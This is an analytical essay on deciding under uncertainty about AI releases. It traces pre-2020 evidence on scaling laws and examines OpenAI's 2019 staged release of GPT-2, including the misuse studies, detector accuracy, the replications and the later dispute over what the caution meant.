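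Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case of the dilemma. Collingridge mostly had in mind technologies that become entrenched over years, whereas a developer loses control of weights the day it publishes them. Controlled access is easy to correct at first, but it too can become entrenched over time, because switching off a service is much harder once hospitals and businesses rely on it. It therefore makes sense to look for serious problems while a service still has few users.

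Collingridge's advice to stay small is harder to follow. Genus and Stirling describe a trade-off between flexibility and economies of scale, and AI developers build large models because they expect returns to scale. Competition adds to the difficulty because, in Collingridge's account, rivals become absorbed in improving one version of a technology and stop exploring alternatives. Genus and Stirling also fault him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology will affect or give them real influence. That is a serious problem for a general-purpose model, which could affect almost anyone. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which examines the dilemma in practice, lists technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among those whose risks are hardest to manage.

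### Planning for many futures

Robust decision making lets people choose easily corrected policies without first agreeing on a forecast. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes how analysts use computers to test a strategy against many plausible futures and identify which futures matter for the decision. They can then revise the strategy and test it again. They look for a strategy that does acceptably well across most of these futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

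In the release example, if p is the probability of harm, releasing now is worth 20 − 70p on average, waiting for perfect information is worth 10 − 10p, and never releasing is worth 0. Waiting is the best choice for every p between one in six and certainty. Below one in six, waiting is worth less than releasing, but never by more than 10, whereas releasing can be worth as much as 50 less than waiting, so people who can't agree on p might still agree to wait.

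If testing misses more than five in twelve harmful models (about 42%), waiting is never the best choice, whatever the value of p. The developer does better to release at once when harm is unlikely, and never to release when it is likely. So two people with very different views of how likely a model is to cause harm can agree that a delay is pointless unless the tests catch enough harmful models, and they can check whether the tests do.

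Lempert and colleagues also recommend adaptive strategies, which people revise as they learn. In *Shaping the Future* (2005), Popper, Lempert and Bankes give the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. A developer could similarly open a model to a few users and decide beforehand which findings would lead it to admit more and which would make it stop. Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. But the method can't test a strategy against a future nobody thought to include, and the plan works only if the chosen warning signs appear before the harm does.

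### Evidence that misleads

New evidence can also move people's beliefs further from the truth for a time, making them more confident of something false. Researchers who study global environmental change call this negative learning.

The ozone layer is a well-documented case. By 1984, scientists expected emissions at the 1980 level to destroy only 2–4% of the world's ozone in the long run. This was less than they had feared, and it supported the many governments that preferred to wait and learn. Then scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica. Their models had generally left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles. Ozone loss at middle latitudes was also larger than predicted. *Learning about ozone depletion* warns that limited observations, combined with simplified models of a complex system, can mislead policymakers.

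More data doesn't necessarily solve this. Climate researchers simulated a planner whose model lacked one feedback that increases warming. The planner updated its beliefs correctly every ten years but attributed the extra warming to the wrong cause, so it became more confident in a wrong answer and the errors in its hundred-year forecasts grew. It therefore cut emissions too little, at an average cost of $1.1 trillion compared with a planner that knew about the feedback. When the missing feedback reduced warming instead, the planner cut emissions too much, but this cost only $10 billion.

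The option-value argument assumes that better evidence improves decisions on average. That holds if the true explanation is among those the planner is considering, but can fail otherwise. A developer that tests a model only for misuses it has already thought of may become more confident with every clean result, even though the real danger is one it hasn't tested for. Before taking an irreversible step based on such results, it should have people who didn't design the tests look for what they leave out. It can also check how far off similar forecasts have been and widen its own range accordingly. In the mid-1970s, even the US Atomic Energy Commission's most conservative forecast of American nuclear capacity in 2000 was more than eight times too high.

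## What could be known about returns to scale before 2020

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, researchers had spent at least eighteen years measuring how language software improves with more data. Their results were scattered across several fields and some were misleading, but a careful reader could have learned a good deal from them.

### More data, 2001 to 2017

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill complained that researchers still trained and compared their methods on a million words or fewer, although hundreds of billions were available online. They worked on a narrow problem, choosing the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two".

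In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill first plotted the accuracy of the best known method as its training text grew to a million words. The curve flattened, which suggested that more text would bring only minor gains. They then collected a billion words and trained five methods on growing portions of them. Accuracy kept rising by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million. A simple method that was among the best at a million words was the worst at a billion.

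The plateau had appeared only because people were looking at too short a range. But more data couldn't fix everything. Banko and Brill examined the errors that one method still made after a billion words, and found that in 42% of them the nearby words it relied on weren't enough to determine the right choice. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (Curran and Osborne, 2002) found that even a billion words didn't give stable frequencies for some single words, and concluded that researchers also needed better statistical models.

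Image recognition had a similar false plateau. Researchers had built larger and larger models but still trained them on the same million or so labelled photographs. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes training at Google on 300 million images, with about a fifth of the labels wrong. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling added about the same amount. An earlier group had seen no further gain at 100 million images, which Sun and colleagues attributed partly to its smaller models. In their tests, the extra data improved object detection by 3% with a large model and by 1.87% with a smaller one. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Mahajan and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern in 2018 with photographs from Instagram.

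These gains were real but easy to dismiss. Training first on the 300 million images took two months on 50 graphics processors and raised accuracy on the standard test from 77.5% to 79.2%.

### Power laws in four fields

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) was the first broad attempt to measure how steeply error falls as training data grows. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, divided training sets into portions that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model for each portion, and plotted its error. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

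In every field tested, the error followed a power law, meaning that it was proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative exponent. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied the error by the same factor. For speech, the exponent was −0.299, so the factor was 2^−0.299, or about 0.81.

| Task | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
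| Predicting the next word | −0.0656 | 4% | 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.0936 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

The measures of error differ between tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Theorists had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and nobody could explain why the measured ones were so much closer to zero.

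Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs lowered the whole curve without changing its slope. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost identical slopes. This made the slope look like a property of the task, which a developer could measure with small models before paying for a large one.

But a reader in December 2017 could have drawn the wrong lesson from that table. Language had the shallowest curves, and Hestness and colleagues warned that language models would need far more data to improve much, so anyone asking where scale would matter most would probably have picked speech or images. Researchers also disagreed about the shape of the curve. Hestness and colleagues thought it curious that Sun and colleagues had reported a logarithmic curve instead of a power law. The two look alike over a short range but give different forecasts over a long one.

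### Growth in compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the amount of arithmetic used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. Compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

Most of the growth in compute came from developers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so the trend could continue for several years, but not much longer. If compute grew tenfold each year and prices didn't fall, the cost of a run would rise from $5 million to $500 billion in five years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the growth "astoundingly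 fast" and argued that spending could sustain it for ten years at most.

Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. They wanted work on safety and malicious use to start immediately, because even a reasonable chance of rapid improvement made it urgent. They made this precautionary argument without knowing how much more compute would improve AI systems. Their only comment on this was that in many fields more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance".

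A month after the GPT-2 announcement, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a bold case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) that people had designed important knowledge into the successful image networks, and that the price of computation was falling more slowly than before. Neither essay estimated how much performance improves with computation, so even someone who agreed with Sutton completely couldn't have said whether a model ten times larger than GPT-2 would be slightly better or much better.

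### The four sizes of GPT-2

OpenAI had published some of the missing numbers along with GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports results for four models trained on the same text and tested without any task-specific training. The table gives three of the tests. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which requires using the wider context. In the Children's Book Test, it has to choose which of ten words fills a gap. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, measures how poorly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

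| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | Children's Book Test, common nouns | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 93.3% | 17.5 |

(OpenAI later corrected the first three sizes to 124, 355 and 774 million.)

Radford and colleagues described the gains across tasks as log-linear, meaning roughly constant for each doubling in model size. They also reported that the largest model was still improving when they stopped training it. Both points suggested that a larger model would do better. But a sceptic could have pointed out that, in the same results, the gain on LAMBADA per doubling fell from about 6 points to 4 and then 3, and the score on common nouns had stopped rising.

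On the day of the announcement, anyone could also have worked out a rough scaling law from the table with a calculator. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, so one can fit a power law to the losses of the smallest and largest models. For WikiText-103 the exponent is 0.092, and the curve passes within 2% of the two models in between. The paper's comparable scores for five other collections of text give exponents between 0.056 and 0.086. Eleven months later, Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.076. Four models covering a thirteenfold range of sizes are weak evidence, though, and only the work of Hestness and colleagues suggested fitting a power law.

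### From a fitted formula to a scaling law

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, published a single formula for both model size and data that September. Apart from a correction for models too small to do better than guessing, it is

error ≈ a/D^α + b/N^β + c,

where D is the amount of data, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted for each task. The first term is the error from having too little data, the second is the error from having too small a model, and c is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. If only N grows, the first term soon dominates and progress stalls, which fits Sun and colleagues' explanation of the plateau in reverse: there, the data had outgrown the model.

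They tested the formula by using it to predict the errors of larger runs from models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% for a standard set of images and 0.5% for WikiText-103. However, their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, so the test did not cover models close to the size of GPT-2.

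Kaplan and colleagues covered that range in January 2020. They trained many models of GPT-2's type on an enlarged version of its training text. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary, and the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the models' shape, and found that it hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. After that, they could treat size as a single number and plot the loss against it on logarithmic scales. The points fell on a straight line, which is what a power law looks like on such a plot:

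L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076.

L is the loss and Nc is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13 parameters. The value of Nc depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The formula applies when the model has plenty of data and trains for long enough.

Nc cancels out in the ratio of two models' losses. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, the factor of 0.95 mentioned earlier. Ten times the parameters multiplies it by 10^−0.076 = 0.839, a cut of about 16%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

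| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Cut from the first row | Typical probability given to the right next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | | 10% |
| 3 billion | 2.19 | 5% | 11% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 16% | 14% |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 30% | 20% |

The last column converts the loss L into a probability, e^−L, which is a geometric average over all tokens. A model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would typically give the right token twice the probability that GPT-2 does.

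Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050 when the developer divides it well between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. They recommended spending most of any increase in compute on larger models, but researchers corrected this advice in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects the original advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

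"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledged that it had no theory to explain the laws, and so no way to tell when to trust them. It also noted that the laws had to fail eventually, because its formulas for compute and for data contradict each other at a large enough scale. It put that point at around a trillion parameters, but the figure could be ten times lower or higher. The trend might therefore have lasted until models were about seventy times the size of GPT-2, or until they were several thousand times its size.

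*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that OpenAI's results for language, obtained at a much larger scale, were very similar to those of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Two groups had reached nearly the same result within four months using ordinary methods, so other groups could probably have found it too.

### What a falling loss leaves out

Because the loss is an average over tokens, it can barely change when a model learns an important skill that affects very few of them. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.00005. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a training run from a different random start changes the loss by about 0.02, more than 400 times as much, so nobody could detect the new skill from the loss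 alone.

A model's loss can also fall without the model becoming more useful or dangerous. For example, a model might cut its loss by 5% just by guessing common words and punctuation slightly better.

Particular skills also needn't improve at the same rate as the average. On LAMBADA, which scores only the last word of each passage, the four GPT-2 models give an exponent of 0.19, at least twice that of any ordinary text in the paper. Success on tasks with many steps can rise faster still, so steady progress on each step can look like a sudden new ability. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 35% of the time.

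Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They wrote that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as the smooth growth of an economy doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

Harm is even harder to predict from a model's loss, because it also depends on people. Whether spammers adopt a language model depends on what it costs compared with hiring writers, and on how well filters and readers spot its output. A developer that had known the exponent of 0.076 in February 2019 could have forecast the loss much better, but its estimate of the probability of harm, which the option-value calculation requires, would hardly have improved.

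### What informed people expected

Some people bet on scale early. KDnuggets' *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016) described an argument by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross that a lack of good data, rather than of good algorithms, had held AI back. On average, breakthroughs had come about 18 years after the key algorithm, but much sooner after the key dataset. OpenAI also believed in scale, and in March 2019 it announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars, much of it in computing. In July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company.

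Others expected progress to stall. In December 2017, the month Hestness and colleagues published their curves, the Google engineer François Chollet wrote that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that the field might be approaching a wall. Chollet's remark was compatible with the measurements, because under a power law each doubling of scale cuts the remaining error by the same proportion, so returns diminish from the start. People could therefore agree on the curve and still disagree about whether further scaling was worth the money.

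Surveys suggest that the scaling results made little impression on most researchers. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was more than 120 years away, so these forecasts were not very firm. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in late 2019, after GPT-2 and most of the evidence above, and the 50% date was 2060. These forecasts also reflect opinions about things other than scale, but researchers who had just become convinced of large returns to scale would probably have moved the date by more than a year.

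### How much was knowable

Anyone who read the literature could have known by the end of 2017 that larger models trained on more data would keep getting better for a while. The evidence came from Microsoft, Google and Baidu, covered several tasks, and included two apparent plateaus that disappeared on further investigation. A developer or funder who assumed in 2019 that language models would stay about as good as GPT-2 was ignoring public results.

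Most people did not know the rate of improvement, but it could have been found. Hestness and colleagues had supplied the method, and Radford and colleagues had published enough numbers for a rough estimate. A better estimate required many training runs, which a few companies could afford and most universities could not. Blaming a government or a small charity for lacking that better estimate in February 2019 would be unfair. OpenAI is harder to excuse, because it had the models, the computers and a stated interest in the question.

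Nobody knew how far the trend would continue or which skills would come with it, and nobody could have found out from the published research. It was reasonable to doubt that lower loss would lead to important new abilities, and also reasonable to bet that it would. It was less reasonable to treat that doubt as a reason to do nothing about safety, since the same evidence did not show that dangerous abilities were far off.

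A few months of experiments with small models could show how the loss would fall with scale, so a short delay before a large commitment was informative and had little downside. But somebody had to build and test a much larger model to learn what it could do. A developer could do this while keeping the weights private.

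## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) that colleagues had already begun the research that became the scaling laws, and that they saw GPT-2 as a precursor to larger models they could build. His account helps explain why OpenAI took so much trouble over a model that many outside researchers thought unremarkable.

### Protection and precedent

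OpenAI feared misuse partly because people could easily adapt GPT-2. It found that after further training on Amazon reviews, the model could write new ones with a chosen star rating. OpenAI therefore withheld the training text and code as well as the full model's weights. It expected few organisations to rebuild the model at first, which would give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. It had predicted in its charter, nearly a year earlier, that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. Biologists and computer-security researchers had long debated when to publish dangerous findings, and OpenAI hoped its "experiment" would give AI researchers a case of their own to study. Clark told MIT Technology Review that August that researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research if they ever built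 artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any mental task at least as well as a person. He said OpenAI was creating those examples because none existed.

A staged release can achieve some of these aims and fail at others. Withholding a model protects nobody once someone else has published an equally good one, but it can still set a precedent, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Many of the people who later argued about GPT-2 were judging its release by different aims.

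### The four steps

In February, OpenAI announced no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, and each later model had roughly two to three times as many parameters as the one before.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
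| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, an updated report |

Before releasing the 355-million-parameter model in May, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others would publish similar models, how much people wanted the model for good purposes, and whether anyone was misusing the version already out. It concluded that the 355-million model carried substantially less risk than the full one and that many groups could already build a model similar to the smaller one. But it published no threshold for any of these factors, so outsiders couldn't tell what finding would have stopped the next release.

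By August, OpenAI was sharing the unpublished models with four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the terms. Partners could use the models only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could withhold permission to publish only on safety grounds.

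### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran two studies of fake news. In the earlier one, GPT-2 continued a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Each size of the model wrote 20 versions, and a person picked the three or four most readable. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger models. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, while 83% found the real ones credible.

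A propagandist who wants thousands of articles won't pick each one by hand, so the second study removed the human editor. Each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of the same article, and a program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

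| Model | Mean credibility | Change from the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | +0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | +0.19 |

The last difference was not statistically significant. A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average of about 3 out of 4 on each question, which is high for text that often contradicted itself. One reader of a story from the 355-million-parameter model complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Other readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it. But the study covered only one news topic and gave no score on the same scale for a genuine article.

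In November OpenAI gave the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to publish the full one. That makes sense for the last step alone, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public and nobody could recall it. But a developer could justify any number of small steps this way, even if they added up to a large one. The score rose by 0.84 between 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and more than three-quarters of that rise came with the step to 774 million, which OpenAI had taken in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up the second study.

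### Training GPT-2 on extremist writing

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, who study terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts and fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of the model on each collection. They then generated about 50 passages from each copy, starting with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and lengthening each answer by feeding its last sentence back to the model.

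Measuring ideology directly is difficult, so the researchers identified the most distinctive words in each copy's output and used an algorithm to sort the passages by topic. The passages separated clearly along ideological lines, but the copies made mistakes. The white supremacist one produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one of its source texts sets out such arguments in order to rebut them.

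Imitation was therefore easy, but the researchers did not measure whether the passages would persuade anyone, and a movement with plenty of human-written propaganda may have little use for more. They thought the more likely danger was volume, since extremists can flood the comments under a video without writing well.

Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. A detector from GROVER, a GPT-2-style model, missed most of the fine-tuned passages. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, investigators would have reason to be suspicious.

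### What 95% detection is worth

OpenAI's own detectors improved over the nine months. Its simple May detector could distinguish human writing from the smallest model's text with 88% accuracy and from the largest model's with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The November detector reached about 95% for the largest model. OpenAI built it on RoBERTa, a language model made for analysing text rather than writing it.

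OpenAI did not think 95% accuracy was enough for a detector used alone, and in August it had estimated that a practical system might need 99.9% to 99.99%. High accuracy matters because people write most of the text online. Suppose one post in a thousand is machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 100,000 posts, it will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 4,995 written by people, so 98% of the posts it flags will be false positives. At 99.9% accuracy, half will be false positives, and at 99.99%, about one in eleven.

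The 95% figure also depended on how the model chose its words. Solaiman and colleagues trained one detector on text that GPT-2 had written by picking from only the 40 most likely next words. It scored about 99% on similar text, but about 50%, no better than chance, when the model picked from its whole vocabulary. Training the detector on text generated with a more varied way of choosing words fixed most of this, but someone trying to evade detection could look for another way of choosing them or fine-tune the model.

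One reassuring finding was that large platforms already fought spam and disinformation by looking at account behaviour, such as how fast a user posts and how many accounts share an internet address. Those signals still work when a machine writes the messages.

### Looking for misuse

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but the talk had died down by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. By November OpenAI had seen no working code and "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

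This was fair evidence about hobbyists and small-time spammers, who tend to talk in public, but poor evidence about governments and organised criminals, who have more skill and better reasons to keep quiet. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

They also identified a danger that the forums could not have revealed. Producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision, which created an incentive to build an easy-to-use public service for it. Such a service would let unskilled people do what only programmers could in 2019. They considered this a substantial threat but could not predict when it would arrive.

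### The replications

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly did. In June, he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after researchers talked to him.

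Two master's students at Brown University went ahead with a replication of GPT-2 later in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that neither student had worked on language models before and that training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, provided by Google. They reported that the model matched GPT-2 closely on most measures of prediction error. They argued that if they could do it, a great many others could too, so OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed that replication was difficult.

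The withheld model therefore had no public equivalent for about six of the nine months before its release. Larger language models also appeared between August and November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, explaining that it wanted to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process".

### Who paid for the delay

The staged release mainly hurt researchers outside the four partnerships. They couldn't check OpenAI's results on the full model or build on it, and the Brown students tried several times to get technical details from the GPT-2 researchers without success. If five groups each used as much computing as the Brown run, together they spent $250,000 rebuilding a model that already existed, although some of them would probably have trained one anyway.

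The students also had to reconstruct the training text, because OpenAI had withheld that too. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were downloading the students' substitute, OpenWebText, nearly 500,000 times a month.

People who wanted to use GPT-2 lost less from the delay. Programmers had already used the smaller versions to build tools for completing code, correcting grammar and helping writers, and the full model would have improved these tools somewhat. Nobody estimated by how much. If the full model was only slightly better than the 774-million-parameter one at writing credible news, it was probably only slightly better at useful writing too, so users lost little from the last three months of delay.

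Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's results only partly support this. Its RoBERTa detector outperformed detectors built from GPT-2 models of the same size, and people could train a RoBERTa detector on the sample outputs OpenAI had published in May. But they couldn't use those samples alone to test detection of text from fine-tuned models, where detection was weakest.

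### The objections of 2019

The loudest complaint in February was about hype. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and that headlines about an AI too dangerous to release followed. It argued that the real news was OpenAI's improvement of a text generator by using more computers and more data. In a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear, obstructing reproducibility, and presenting the work as unprecedented.

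The technical part of this complaint was accurate but not decisive. If OpenAI could get a much better model just by adding data and computing power, it could expect to do so again, which made the method more significant than any one model. The complaint about publicity is harder to answer, because OpenAI had run few experiments on misuse before making its claims and let alarming headlines substitute for that evidence.

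In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang of Stanford University argued that OpenAI should publish the model. According to Dynamically Typed's *Should OpenAI open-source their impressive new language model?*, Zhang thought that artists and pranksters would use a public model in ways that showed ordinary people what machines could now write, while a secret model would be available only to states and organisations able to copy it. This is a serious point, because OpenAI couldn't monitor how states used such models. The Gradient also published a reply to Zhang that disputed the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

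Several people thought withholding GPT-2 achieved little in itself but was still worth doing. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that later projects would now see it as an option. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intention but doubted it needed so much fanfare.

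The precedent had some effect that year. Etzioni's institute and the University of Washington released GROVER in stages. Hugging Face withheld some of its models, and AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator that was the same size as models already public. OpenAI itself did not routinely release its later language models openly. Its chief operating officer, quoted in Willison (2025), described an open language model planned for 2025 as the company's first since GPT-2.

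### The argument over what the caution meant

OpenAI revisited the case in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could practise for the moment only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which was how it had treated GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers learn from releasing one system how to make the next one safe, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

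Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research before leaving, objected strongly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it. He said none of this assumed that AGI would come suddenly. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* adds that he considered the caution necessary and responsible.

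The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI wrote about fake news, impersonation and spam in February, and about replication and ease of use in May, but didn't mention a sudden leap either time. OpenAI's later version has some basis in Clark's remark about needing historical examples before AGI arrives. Practice was therefore certainly one motive, though people can practise for gradual change as well as for a leap.

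Both sides had an interest in their version, since Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI in 2025 had products to ship. Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was setting up a rule under which people who raise concerns need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company will "just keep shipping". GPT-2 appears to have been harmless, but that would be a poor argument for such a wait-and-see policy, because nobody could have known it in February 2019.

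Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, described a different problem to Nolan. Learning from one release to the next works best when developers release often and change little each time, but some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. GPT-2 was an easy case in this respect because its four models differed only in size.

### A risk foreseen too early

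In his retrospective, Clark is more critical of the 2019 decision than Brundage is. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that by 2024 the effects seemed less serious than he had expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade text to make money, was not on the list.

Clark blames the mistake in timing on a failure of imagination. He and his colleagues had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had comparable skills. Large-scale misuse came only with simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. Solaiman and colleagues had come close to this conclusion by November 2019, when they warned about an easy-to-use public service for generating text. So the nine months of study improved OpenAI's understanding of the danger, even though OpenAI couldn't predict when it would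 arrive.

He also suspects that the delay backfired by making people want to prove OpenAI wrong, and that publishing GPT-2 without a delay would have led to fewer replications. He may be right, and the Brown group did publish partly to show that it could be done. But fewer replications would not have reduced exposure, because everyone would have had the original from February.

Clark's other argument is about cost. He took a public estimate that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019, doubled it to $100,000 for safety, and calculated that the same job cost at most $500 in 2024. On average, the price halved about every eight months. Willison (2024) reported that a project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy had trained the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. Clark concludes that nobody can control a technology that gets so much cheaper so quickly. This is a good argument against trying to contain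 a model for five years, but a weaker one against delaying its release by a few months to prepare.

Clark's advice for 2024 was to favour a few policies that are "robustly good in all futures" over policies designed for one forecast. His main example, proposed in the original GPT-2 announcement, was for governments to measure what AI systems can do and track their effects on society. This work is useful whether models improve quickly or slowly. He was wary of licences, development pauses and new regulators because governments rarely give up powers once they have them, an irreversibility argument like the one against releasing model weights. But a policy that suits every future may be too weak for the worst ones, and Clark admitted that strong regulation might prove necessary if models kept improving with scale.

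### Whether waiting had option value

OpenAI could not undo the publication of GPT-2's weights, so waiting had option value if useful evidence would arrive in time and rivals wouldn't make the delay pointless. OpenAI released the four models one at a time, from smallest to largest. Each release was permanent, but OpenAI kept control of any larger models.

The delay produced useful evidence, but most of the best evidence came from partners with private access, so OpenAI could have commissioned the Cornell and Middlebury studies before announcing anything. Staging the release also made it possible to see what the public did with the smaller models. This could reveal quick and clumsy misuse, but not misuse that depended on better models and simpler tools, which were years away.

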